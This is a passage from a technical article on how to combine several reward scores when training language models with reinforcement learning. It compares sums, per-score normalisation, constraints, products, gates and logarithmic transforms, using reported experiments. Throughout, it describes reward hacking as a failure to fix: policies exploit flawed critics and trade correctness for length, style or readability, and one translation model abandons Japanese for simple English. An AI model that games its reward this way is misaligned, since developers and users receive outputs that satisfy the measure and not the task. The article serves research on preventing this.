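The combination of signals seems to matter. A simpler rule from earlier work, which gives more weight to lower-scoring criteria, reached 43.5% accuracy. Removing any one of AMRP's three signals left accuracy between 56.3% and 57.1%, still above that of the untrained model.

On other tasks the results vary more. When ArmoRM supplied three highly correlated scores, AMRP improved on equal weights by only about half a point. On the long-answer questions of ELI5, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness score from 21.7 to 65.3, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct's only from 22.2 to 23.5. This difference may mean that the Llama model learned something the automatic evaluator rewards besides correctness.

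AMRP treats no score as primary unless the developer sets preferred weights. It raises the weight of any score that is lagging, unstable or stalled, even though the cause may be an unreliable judge. Yuan and colleagues themselves caution that the method does not validate the rewards. AMRP also uses the same weights for every prompt, so when no response in the group solves a problem, the update still favours good format and length, however large the weight on accuracy.

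### Normalising each score separately

Another reason why one score dominates is that it varies more than the others within a group. *MO-GRPO* corrects for this by standardising each score before adding:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rᵢₖ − mean of score k) / (standard deviation of score k),

where rᵢₖ is response i's result on score k, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. In the earlier example of a hard problem, brevity had a correlation of 0.92 with the advantage and correctness one of 0.40. After separate standardisation, both are 0.71. The units of a score also stop mattering, because shifting or stretching it leaves its standardised values unchanged. This is useful for reward models, whose scores have no natural zero.

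*MO-GRPO* tests the correction on English-to-Japanese translation, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one score for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese is to read. The model trained with ordinary GRPO avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually all Japanese, answering in simple English with a near-perfect readability score of 0.99. On the test set, GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the scores were standardised separately in training.

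NVIDIA's *group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization* (GDPO) uses the same formula and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that adding more scores does not make the updates larger. Its purpose is to preserve information that GRPO loses. For example, with two responses and two pass-or-fail scores, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 if one response earns nothing and the other earns one point. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by n − 1.) It gives the same advantages if the second response earns both points. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, before the rescaling.

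GDPO recovers the difference between one success and two, but gives the policy no signal about which success matters. If one response is correct and long and the other is wrong and short, each has a normalised score of +0.71 on one measure and −0.71 on the other. These cancel, so both responses have zero advantage under GDPO, as they do under GRPO.

In larger groups, separate normalisation gives more credit to whichever success is rarer. Suppose a group of eight contains four long, correct answers, one short, wrong answer and three that earn nothing. If we divide by n, as in the earlier examples, and leave out GDPO's rescaling, the advantages are as follows.

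| Responses | Ordinary GRPO | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct, long | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| One wrong, short | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| Three wrong, long | −1.29 | −1.38 |

The short, wrong answer now beats the correct ones because it is the only short one. If four responses were short and wrong and one was long and correct, the correct answer would get the +1.65 instead. Separate normalisation can therefore help a model discover a shortcut faster while the shortcut is still rare, and help correct answers recover once it is common.

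The training curves in *GDPO* are consistent with this. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was rewarded for correctness and for staying within a 4,000-token limit. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps.

GDPO's measured gains are moderate. In a tool-calling task, where the policy has to call outside software with the right arguments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached an average accuracy of 32.8% over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. Correct formatting rose from 76.3% with GRPO to 80.7% with GDPO. In mathematics, the largest gains were on AIME.

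| AIME accuracy | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

All three models still ended below their starting accuracy, but far fewer of their responses were over the length limit. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the share fell from 91.5% to 6.5%. On the easier benchmarks, GRPO and GDPO were often within a point of each other. Yuan and colleagues found a larger difference when they weighted their own three scores equally. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy was then 52.5% with GDPO and 37.5% with GRPO. Adding AMRP's weights to GDPO raised the average to 57.2%.

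GDPO makes small weights more dependable. It applies each weight after standardising the score, so a lone short answer in a group of failures receives an advantage of 2.65 times the weight, rather than 2.65 regardless of the weight. The later rescaling uses the whole batch and would cancel the weight only if hardly anything else in the batch varied. But a policy may still optimise the easier score first, as the runs with different length weights showed. In the tests by Li and colleagues, *MO-GRPO*'s equal-weight version collapsed much as the plain sum did.

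In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports four successive designs that standardised each reward component separately, none of which did better than a single combined reward. Verma was training an agent that answers questions by searching over several turns. Its reward had five components: overlap with the reference answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions.

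Verma blames the correlations between the components. An agent that searches well tends to ground its answers well and also to cost more, so the signals partly cancel. But two scores that rise together reinforce each other in the sum, so the cancellation must come from components that oppose each other, such as grounding and cost. Dilution is another possible cause. If five components are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each has a correlation of only 1/√5, or 0.45, with the advantage, so the answer score has no more influence than the redundancy penalty.

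The report is weak evidence against NVIDIA's method. Verma also uses the name GDPO, but his method is a variant, and his description does not include the rescaling across the batch, without which NVIDIA's researchers saw occasional failures to converge. One of the four runs crashed or became unstable, and another ran out of memory. The combined reward that the runs failed to beat already made credit for good behaviour depend on correctness, and training with it also used a separate technique to keep the policy's choices varied. The comparison therefore suggests that separate normalisation added nothing to a gated reward in this task, but it provides little evidence about whether separate normalisation improves a plain sum.

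### Targets instead of maxima

A constraint sets a target level for a score, and exceeding that level earns no extra reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to composite rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, before most current methods existed. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured overlap with a reference reply, and another, from a trained classifier, measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they maximised either score alone, an average of other text-quality measures first rose and then fell. They call the turning point the *proxy point*. The best combination of the two scores differed from the two separate proxy points, and they attribute this to the correlation between the scores.

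Their constrained policies stay as close as possible to the original model while bringing each score to its proxy point. *Lagrange multipliers* turn these requirements into weights. Let J₀ be the main objective, here closeness to the original model, and suppose that the average of score i, Jᵢ, has to reach a threshold θᵢ. Training maximises

J₀ + μ₁(J₁ − θ₁) + … + μ_N(J_N − θ_N),

and after each update it changes the multiplier μᵢ in proportion to θᵢ − Jᵢ, without letting it fall below zero. The weight of a score therefore grows while the score is too low and shrinks once it is high enough. If the requirement is to hit the threshold exactly, the multiplier can also become negative, so that exceeding the threshold costs reward.

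This removes the incentive to keep raising an easy score. But while the multipliers are fixed, the policy is still maximising a weighted sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the constrained and ordinary scores as a single total. A response can therefore still make up for failing on one score by doing well on another. The requirement also applies to the average over responses, so a policy that must be correct 60% of the time can guess on the other 40%.

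Training may fail to meet even a limit on average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that the theory guarantees the constraint only on average over the policies produced during training, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model in that way. It instead proposes a fixed-weight penalty that applies only while the expected cost is above the threshold.

The multipliers also take time to adjust. Moskovitz and colleagues kept them between −1 and 1 with a smooth function. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which re-implemented the method, reports that this function made the multipliers fall too slowly after the policy met a constraint and rise too slowly after it broke one. The paper replaces the function with a simple cut-off at the same limits. Slow adjustment is a problem when a policy can collapse within a few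 steps. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090 in five steps. If they had required an accuracy of 0.3 and changed the multiplier by a tenth of the shortfall at each step, it would have risen by only about 0.06 in that time. A reward with Lagrange multipliers was among those that collapsed in Li and colleagues' comparison.

### Limiting how much one score can pay

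Weights also fail when a learned critic's score has no upper limit, because a policy that finds a flaw in the critic can go on raising the total through that flaw alone. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the score through a curve that flattens out:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)),

where r is the reward model's score for the policy's response and r_ref its score for a response by the original model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the first response beats the second. A response that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores 2 higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 higher earns 0.99. The curve is steepest where training starts, and there is little to gain at the top, where they found exploitation more likely.

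After Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO on the raw reward for one epoch, a judge preferred its responses to the starting model's only 0.1% of the time, with a correction for length. With the shaped reward, the figure was 70.8%. Scaling the reward to the range between its running minimum and maximum gave 67.0%, while standardising it with a running mean and standard deviation gave 0.03%. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean gave 0.0%, so a limit on the score is not enough by itself. Clipping may have failed because its limit rises with the running mean as the policy's scores rise, whereas the two rewards that worked best can never exceed 1.

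Shaping helped less under GRPO, which supports Fu and colleagues' explanation that large rewards do harm mainly by making PPO's value function hard to train. One of their four base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse even on the raw reward. They also acknowledge that shaping did little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mostly kept the policy from deteriorating afterwards.

Their experiments shape a single reward-model score. In a sum of several scores, the same curve would cap what each learned critic can contribute, so a flaw in one could offset at most a known amount of the correctness score. The policy could still earn easy points in place of hard ones. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy, format and length scores already lay between 0 and 1, and the policy still gave up accuracy for the other two.

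### Scoring more attributes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that a reward model that rates several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, might be harder to exploit than one that gives a single score. They reason that a policy cannot maximise the overall score through helpfulness alone while neglecting verbosity.

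Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on prompts unlike those in the reward models' training data, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Averaging an ordinary reward model with a separate multi-attribute one worked well under PPO. But when they generated up to 405 responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the pair did worse than the ordinary reward model alone, because the multi-attribute model, which had much less training data, was too inaccurate. They then trained one network with two outputs, an overall preference score and a set of attribute scores. With this network, the larger model's ratings of the policy's responses rose steadily in both tests.

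The network's preference score alone worked about as well as the average of both outputs. The policy could therefore benefit without any attribute scores in its reward, which suggests that learning to predict the attributes improved the network's estimate of quality. That is a good reason to train reward models on more attributes, but it does not support the argument that several scores in the reward constrain one another. When Zhang and colleagues do use the attribute scores, they average them, so an extra point for coherence makes up for a lost point on correctness. Their theorem has the same limitation because, under its assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum only for the average of the attribute scores, and any single attribute can still be poor.

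## What changes when scores are multiplied

When sub-scores are added, a gain in one offsets a loss in another at a fixed rate, but when they are multiplied, the rate depends on the scores. Suppose response A scores 0.2 for correctness and 1.0 for style, and response B scores 0.6 on both. Both sum to 1.2, but their products are 0.20 and 0.36, so multiplication favours B, the more balanced response.

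### What a small improvement is worth

Let c be the correctness score and s the style score. In the sum c + s, an extra 0.1 on either score adds 0.1 to the reward. In the product c × s, an extra 0.1 of style adds 0.1c, and an extra 0.1 of correctness adds 0.1s. With more scores, the rate of gain from raising one factor is the product of all the others:

∂(s₁s₂…s_K)/∂sᵢ = s₁ × … × sᵢ₋₁ × sᵢ₊₁ × … × s_K.

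Raising an easy score therefore adds little to the product while another score is near zero. If a response scores 0.05 for correctness, raising its style score from 0.3 to 1.0 adds 0.7 to the sum but only 0.035 to the product. For response A, a small gain in correctness raises the product five times as much as an equal gain in style, while for B the two gains raise it equally.

Verma's first reward for the search agent lacked this dependence and was, in Verma's words, "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one". It was a sum, so its other components counted even when the answer was wrong.

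Policy-gradient training does not differentiate the reward, so these derivatives are shorthand for comparing two sampled responses that differ slightly on one score. Because the scores are multiplied within each response, it also matters whether the same responses score well on both. Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct and half are short, with one point for each. The average sum is 1 regardless of the overlap. The average product is 0.5 if the correct responses are the short ones, and 0 if they are the long ones. A constraint on average scores, such as one enforced with Lagrange multipliers, is met by both policies or by neither.

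GRPO can undo much of the protection from multiplying scores, because it standardises rewards within each group of responses. Suppose eight responses all score 0.05 for correctness, and one scores 1 for style while the others score 0. The products are 0.05 and seven zeros, so the stylish response gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as with a sum. The protection returns if the group contains a better response. If one of the other seven instead scores 0.6 for correctness and 0.5 for style, it gets an advantage of 2.61 and the stylish, wrong response gets 0.06. With a sum, the wrong response would still get 1.68.

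If a checker gives every wrong answer exactly zero, the product is also zero, so a group containing only wrong answers has no reward differences for GRPO to enlarge. Training on that group therefore pushes the model towards neither better style nor correctness.

### Means, minima and thresholds

Several other rules limit how much one score can make up for another. The table's last column shows how many points of style one point of correctness is worth for small changes at A.

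| Rule | Formula | A | B | Exchange rate at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | c + s | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Product | c × s | 0.20 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | √(c × s) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Sum of logarithms | ln c + ln s | −1.61 | −1.02 | 5 |
| Minimum | the lower of c and s | 0.20 | 0.60 | unlimited |
| Smooth gate | s / (1 + e^(−10(c − 0.5))) | 0.05 | 0.44 | 9.5 |
| Hard gate | s if c ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | neither counts |

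The *weighted geometric mean* of K scores is

R = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × s_K^w_K,

where the weights add up to 1. Its derivative with respect to sᵢ is wᵢR/sᵢ, so a given score pays more the lower it is. With equal weights it ranks responses as the product does, but it doesn't shrink as scores are added. Ten scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.35 and a geometric mean of 0.9.

*C-MORAL* (2026) trains language models to improve molecules on several properties at once. It uses the geometric mean with GRPO and describes this mean as a continuous approximation of the minimum. The approximation is loose. Response A's geometric mean of 0.45 is closer to its ordinary average (0.6) than to its minimum (0.2).

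The minimum rules out compensation entirely, because only the lowest score counts. It also removes any reason to maintain the others, so A could lose most of its style at no cost. A *smooth minimum* is a compromise. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, used one to train a controller for the magnets of a fusion device:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢe^(αsᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αsᵢ).

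This is the weighted average when α = 0, and it is close to the lowest score when α is below about −5. For response A, with equal weights and α = −5, it is 0.21.

At that setting, lowering A's style score from 1.0 to 0.8 raises the reward to 0.23, because the lower score gets more weight in the average and is still far above the correctness score. In general, raising a score lowers the reward once that score exceeds the reward by more than 1/|α|, here 0.2. With a product of positive scores, raising any score always raises the reward.

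Tracey and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing α. A value near zero gives the policy a weak incentive to improve every score. A strongly negative value concentrates the incentive on the worst score, which harms exploration. In one simulated task, the controller had to bring two special points of the magnetic field together. With a lenient score for their position, the average error was 0.67 cm. Using a stricter score from the start of training increased the error to 1.20 cm, whereas switching to the stricter score in a second phase reduced it to 0.29 cm. Tracey and colleagues attribute the larger error partly to the emphasis on the worst score, which hid progress on the others. But these runs varied the strictness of the score and not α, so they don't separate the effect of that emphasis from the effect of strictness.

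Designers sometimes want a gain in one score to make up for a loss in another. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) also combines its scores with a smooth minimum, then adds 0 or 1 depending on the phase the plasma has reached. The smooth minimum lies between 0 and 1, so the extra point can outweigh any loss in it. The controller can therefore let the plasma's shape and position drift briefly while it moves to the next phase.

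A *hard gate* multiplies the other scores by 1 if a given score reaches a threshold τ, and by 0 if it does not. No amount of style earns anything below the threshold. Above it, the gate offers no reason to become more correct. A *smooth gate* replaces the jump with a curve such as

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − τ))),

which approaches the hard gate as k grows. The table uses τ = 0.5 and k = 10, so the gate is 0.05 at A's correctness and 0.73 at B's. Its slope is kg(1 − g), which is greatest at the threshold, so the policy has most to gain from improving responses that narrowly fail or narrowly pass.

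### Products in simulated control

Researchers who train simulated robots and animated characters have multiplied scores for years. In *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a standard set of simulated tasks, a function returns 1 when a quantity such as speed is within a target range, and less when it is outside. Tassa and colleagues note that because these terms lie between 0 and 1, designers can average or multiply them and stay in that range. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) approximates a walking reward of this kind as a height term times a speed term, so a robot that moves quickly while lying on the ground earns little.

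Researchers have both added and multiplied scores when training characters to imitate human movement. *SFV* (2018) trains characters to copy skills from video with a weighted sum of 0.65 for pose, 0.1 for velocity, 0.15 for the positions of the hands and feet, and 0.1 for the centre of mass. In principle, a character with entirely the wrong pose could still earn 0.35 from the other three terms. *SimPoE* (2021) instead multiplies four scores, for joint angles, velocities, joint positions and the match with the video image, so a policy cannot earn a high reward while neglecting any of them. *PhysHOI* (2023) also multiplies its scores, for a humanoid handling objects, and includes a factor for correct contact. Without that factor, the humanoid could learn to move much as in the recording but touch the object in the wrong way.

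These products allow more compensation than they seem to. Each score in *SimPoE* has the form e^(−α × error), and multiplying such scores adds the errors:

e^(−α₁E₁) × e^(−α₂E₂) = e^(−(α₁E₁ + α₂E₂)).

The product ranks motions by a weighted sum of their errors, so a smaller pose error can make up for a larger velocity error at a fixed rate. For example, with both weights α equal to 1, errors of 2 and 0 give the same reward as errors of 1 and 1. Whether multiplication prevents a trade-off therefore depends on how the designer turned measurements into scores. A high reward still requires all the errors to be small.

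### A product treats every score alike

When scores are multiplied, improving the lowest one raises the reward most, even if it is not the most important. A response C that scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for style has a product of 0.18, so it ranks below A, which is mostly wrong but stylish. An extra 0.1 of style would add 0.09 to C's reward, while an extra 0.1 of correctness would add only 0.02. A policy that is usually right but writes plainly would learn mainly to improve its style, even if its answers became somewhat less correct.

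The same symmetry affects pass-or-fail scores. In Li and colleagues' model, with a compatibility of 0.1 and a success rate of 0.9, the sum favours the auxiliary action, which solves the task in only 10% of cases. Under the product, a response earns a point only if it passes on both scores. Each action does so 10% of the time, so both average 0.10. The product removes the preference for the auxiliary action but creates none for the primary action, which solves the task in 91% of cases. The minimum has the same flaw, because it equals the product for pass-or-fail scores.

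A *prerequisite gate* breaks the symmetry by paying for the primary score alone and for the auxiliary score only in combination with it. The simplest formula is

R = c + c × s = c(1 + s).

In Li and colleagues' model, the primary action now averages 1.01 (0.91 + 0.10) and the auxiliary action averages 0.20 (0.10 + 0.10). The ranking of the three graded responses also changes.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Sum | Product | Prerequisite gate |
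|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.08 |

The derivative of the reward is 1 + s with respect to the correctness score c, and c with respect to the style score s. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, a small gain in correctness raises the reward at least as much as an equal gain in style.

A formula from humanoid robotics connects this gate with the plain product. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, multiply a robot's task reward by

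β + (1 − β) × style,

where the style score measures how close the movement is to what a generative model of human motion would produce. A third factor discourages jerky actions. With β = 0, the first two factors form a plain product, and with β = 1, style has no effect. With β = 0.5, they equal half of c(1 + s) if c is the task reward, and GRPO would treat the two formulas identically. The floor β limits how much of the task reward an unnatural movement can cost, so the robot can still learn the task while it moves badly. Cheng and colleagues used this gate for walking. For carrying boxes and playing tennis, they kept the scores separate, with a value function for each, and added the standardised advantages.

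*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a similar floor in a reward for language-model reasoning. For each of four kinds of low-value step, the reward includes a factor 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps of that kind and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.5, a response made up entirely of one of these kinds of step would keep half its credit rather than none. The reward also includes a factor for useful steps and a factor for brevity, 1/(1 + α ln(N + 1)), where N measures length.

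The formula in *SCOPE-RL* can reward shortening a response even when this lowers the score for useful steps, although the paper says that shortening helps only if it preserves that score. If α were 0.1, cutting N from 20 to 5 would raise the brevity factor by about 11%, which would more than offset a 9% fall in the score for useful steps.

A prerequisite gate on graded scores can also reward trading correctness for style. If C's style rises to 1.0 while its correctness falls to 0.6, its reward under c(1 + s) increases from 1.08 to 1.20. A hard threshold at 0.5 doesn't prevent such trades among responses that reach it. If those responses earn c + s, C earns 1.1 with its original scores, while a response with a correctness of 0.5 and perfect style earns 1.5. The gate guarantees that every correct response outranks every wrong one only when correctness is pass-or-fail, because correct responses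 then earn between 1 and 2 and wrong ones earn nothing.

### Signs, zero points and weights

Multiplication can reward bad outputs when scores are negative, because two negatives make a positive. If Yan and colleagues had multiplied their validity and repetition scores instead of adding them, an invalid and extremely repetitive proof would have earned −1 × −1 = +1, as much as a valid proof with no repetition. A single negative score also reverses the incentive to improve the other score. When correctness is −1, raising style from 0.5 to 1 lowers the product from −0.5 to −1, so a policy learns to use worse style in its wrong answers.

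Shifting the scores until they are all positive removes the sign problem but changes the ranking. If we add 1 to the correctness of A and B, their products become 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.20 and 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so A scores higher than B. When scores are summed instead, the shift adds the same constant to every response's total, so the advantages don't change.

Doubling one score for every output gives it more weight in a sum, but it doubles every product and so leaves their ranking unchanged. Designers therefore have to choose units carefully when they add scores, and zero points when they multiply them. Choosing a zero point is difficult for reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no natural zero.

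For the same reason, ordinary weights have no effect in a product. Multiplying correctness by 2 doubles the rewards of both A and B, and GRPO then cancels the factor. Weights have to be applied as exponents instead. With c² × s, A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.22, so B's reward is 5.4 times A's, up from 1.8 times. With an exponent of 2, a 1% rise in correctness increases the reward about as much as a 2% rise in style.

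ByteDance had to solve both problems for a shopping service, where a policy chooses and orders the items that a customer sees. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a reward that is the weighted geometric mean of four learned scores, for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases, with the weights as exponents. For each request, training samples 32 lists of items. Each score is rescaled so that the worst list gets 0 and the best about 1, and any value below 0.0001 is then raised to 0.0001.

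With four equal weights, the floor contributes a factor of 0.0001^0.25 = 0.1. The worst list on any one score would thus get 90% less reward than an otherwise identical list that is best on that score. This would happen even if all 32 lists were excellent and differed only slightly, because the zero point is relative to the group.

The method produced the largest estimated gains over the existing system in orders (31%, against 26% for GRPO and 25% for GDPO) and sales value (29%, against 21% and 11%). GDPO did best on clicks, with 15% against 8%. ByteDance reports that no method was best on every objective and that results varied too much between days to establish a significant ranking.

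The estimates also come from learned critics of the kind that supplied the reward, and a test with real customers shows that such estimates can be misleading. A policy trained with a single reward model for clicks, orders and sales had a higher estimated gain in sales value than one trained with an ensemble of three (34% against 29%). In the test, however, the single-model policy raised sales per user by 1.4%, compared with 2.6% for the ensemble policy. The geometric mean limits how far one score can make up for another, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores.

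### Logarithms and the logical AND

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding log scores ranks individual responses exactly as multiplying does, but it gives training different incentives. For correctness c and style s, the derivative of ln c + ln s with respect to s is 1/s, whatever the value of c. Raising style from 0.3 to 1.0 therefore adds 1.2 to the reward whether the answer is nearly right or badly wrong. Taking logarithms preserves how the product trades one score against another, but loses the property that raising an easy score adds little reward while another score is near zero.

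The two rewards can also rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always produces responses like B, while another produces perfect responses half the time and responses that score 0.1 on both measures the other half. The second policy has a higher average product than the first (about 0.51 versus 0.36) but a lower average log reward (−2.30 versus −1.02).

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a sum of logarithms from a definition of what training should achieve. The policy should behave like the original model restricted to good responses. Each response's original probability should therefore be multiplied by p^(1/γ), where p is the probability that the response is good and γ controls the strength of the change. Standard training with reward models maximises the average reward u minus γ times a measure of how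 far the policy has moved from the original model. In the ideal case, this multiplies each probability by e^(u/γ). The two expressions agree if u = ln p.

To obtain p from a reward model, Wang and colleagues call a response good if it beats a reference response to the same prompt. The probability of this, written σ(r − r_ref), is the shaped reward that Fu and colleagues later used without the logarithm. For several reward models, the combined reward is

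u = Σ ln σ(rᵢ − rᵢ,ref).

If the judgements are independent, the sum of their log-probabilities is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum, so adding raw rewards gives no preference between them. The chances of beating the reference on both properties are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. With γ = 1, the transformed reward therefore favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

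The transformation also means that raising an already high score adds almost no reward. With the raw reward and γ = 1, raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes a response about ten times as probable relative to the original model. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. The slope of ln σ(r − r_ref) is 1 − p, where p is the chance of beating the reference, so it is near 1 for a poor score and near 0 for a good one. But the slope for each property depends only on that property's score, so the policy is still rewarded for improving an easy property until it satisfies it, however badly the response does on the others.

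Independence here means that, for a given response, knowing the verdict on one property doesn't help predict the verdict on another. A bias that several judges share would violate it. If we read the scores of A and B as probabilities, A has a 0.2 probability of being good in both respects whether or not the verdicts are independent, since its style is certain to pass. For B, the probability is 0.36 if the verdicts are independent, but could be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.6. The upper limit is the minimum of the two scores, reached when the verdicts always agree. B therefore never ranks below A, but the size of its lead depends on whether the verdicts are independent, which developers rarely check.

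Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They used two small reward models to score responses during training, and a larger one, not used in training, to evaluate the results. A response counted as a win if it beat the median of the starting model's responses on both properties. The comparison was fair because they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 for the ordinary sum and reported the best result.

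The transformed rewards won more often than the ordinary sum at every distance from the original model. They also did so when the researchers skipped training and chose the best of up to 191 responses by the combined score. Little reward hacking occurred in that test or in runs that stayed close to the original model, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gain there mainly to the AND. The two scores of a typical response were also closer together than with the ordinary sum. The advantage was much larger in runs that moved further from the original model, because the ordinary sum led to reward hacking.

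The reference score, which sets the zero point, was essential. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without applying the logarithmic curve made no difference, and applying the curve with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than leaving the reward unchanged. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Helpfulness needed a separate reference for each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled responses.

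### A utility function from economics

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal et al., 2025) starts from the economic idea that bread is worth more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one. The *Inada conditions* formalise this idea for a utility function. They require that more of a good always increases utility, but by less and less, and that the value of an additional unit tends to zero as the good becomes plentiful and to infinity as the amount approaches zero. The logarithm meets all four conditions, so a sum of log scores is also the total utility of someone who consumes each score as a separate good.

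Since the scores of reward models can be negative, Maura-Rivero and colleagues apply the curve only above a threshold τ, and use a straight line below it. With their preferred curve, the logarithm, the transformed score is

ln(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and β(r − τ) otherwise.

With thresholds of 0.5 and β = 2, response A earns 2 × (−0.3) + ln 1.5 = −0.19 and B earns 2 ln 1.1 = 0.19. The penalty for a low score is steeper than in a plain sum but not infinitely steep, so the fourth Inada condition does not hold. The transform changes the exchange rate between scores but does not create a gate, because if harmlessness is below its threshold and helpfulness is left untransformed, two extra points of helpfulness still make up for one lost point of harmlessness.

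They tested this last arrangement, with only the harmlessness score transformed, on Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model. A language-model judge compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the transformed version won about 34% of comparisons, lost 11% and tied 55%, so it won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that had a winner. The plain sum weighted both scores equally, so the test doesn't show whether a larger weight on harmlessness would have done as well.

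Changing one parameter at a time gave a less orderly picture.

| Setting | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper penalty and logarithm | 75% | 52% |
| Logarithm only | 88% | 7% |
| Steeper penalty only | 65% | 60% |

Without the steeper penalty, the model became evasive and lost nearly all the helpfulness comparisons that had a winner. This is hard to explain from the formula, since flattening the reward for very harmless answers should make evasion less attractive. In another set of runs, which transformed only the helpfulness score with a threshold of −3, the share of helpfulness wins was 41% at β = 1, 15% at β = 2 and 59% at β = 3. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge some sensitivity to these settings, but such irregular swings suggest that chance differences between runs also play a part. The headline result comes from the best-performing of several settings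 tried.

They also used a threshold of zero for every prompt, although a fixed reference of zero had harmed training in Wang and colleagues' test. The two experiments differed in the curve, the model and the property transformed, so a fixed threshold of zero may work for some reward models, but a developer would have to test it on the one in use.

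## Paying other rewards only when the answer is correct

Zero points and thresholds are hard to choose for a reward model, but an answer checker already has both. It returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a designer can withhold every other reward when the checker returns 0.

### A length reward for correct answers only

NVIDIA's researchers made the length reward depend on correctness after they found that lowering its weight made little difference. The general rule in *GDPO* is a hard gate that counts an easy score only if a harder, more important one reaches a set threshold. In their test on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a response earned the length point only if it was correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens. Correctness still earned its own point, so the total was the prerequisite gate c + c × s, where c is correctness and s is the length score.

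The earlier group of eight had four long, correct answers, one short, wrong answer and three that failed on both scores. Without a gate, the short, wrong answer had an advantage of +0.77 under GRPO and +1.65 under separate normalisation. The gate removes that answer's only point, so both methods then give +1 to each correct answer and −1 to each wrong one.

The table compares the two length rewards at equal weight. The last column gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME.

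| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, length always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, length paid if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, length always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, length paid if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The gate largely prevented the early drop in correctness seen with the ungated length reward. Its effect on final accuracy was smaller. Under GRPO, it raised the AIME score by three points but lowered scores on three of the other benchmarks by about a point each, so the average did not change. Under GDPO, it raised the AIME score by 4.6 points and the average by 1.4. AIME has only 30 problems, so a three-point gain means one more problem solved.

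The gate also made the length limit less effective, especially on hard problems, because a wrong answer no longer gains anything by being short. On MATH, an easier benchmark, only 2.7% of responses went over the limit under GRPO with the gate. The weaker limit is a drawback for developers who also want to save computation on failed attempts.

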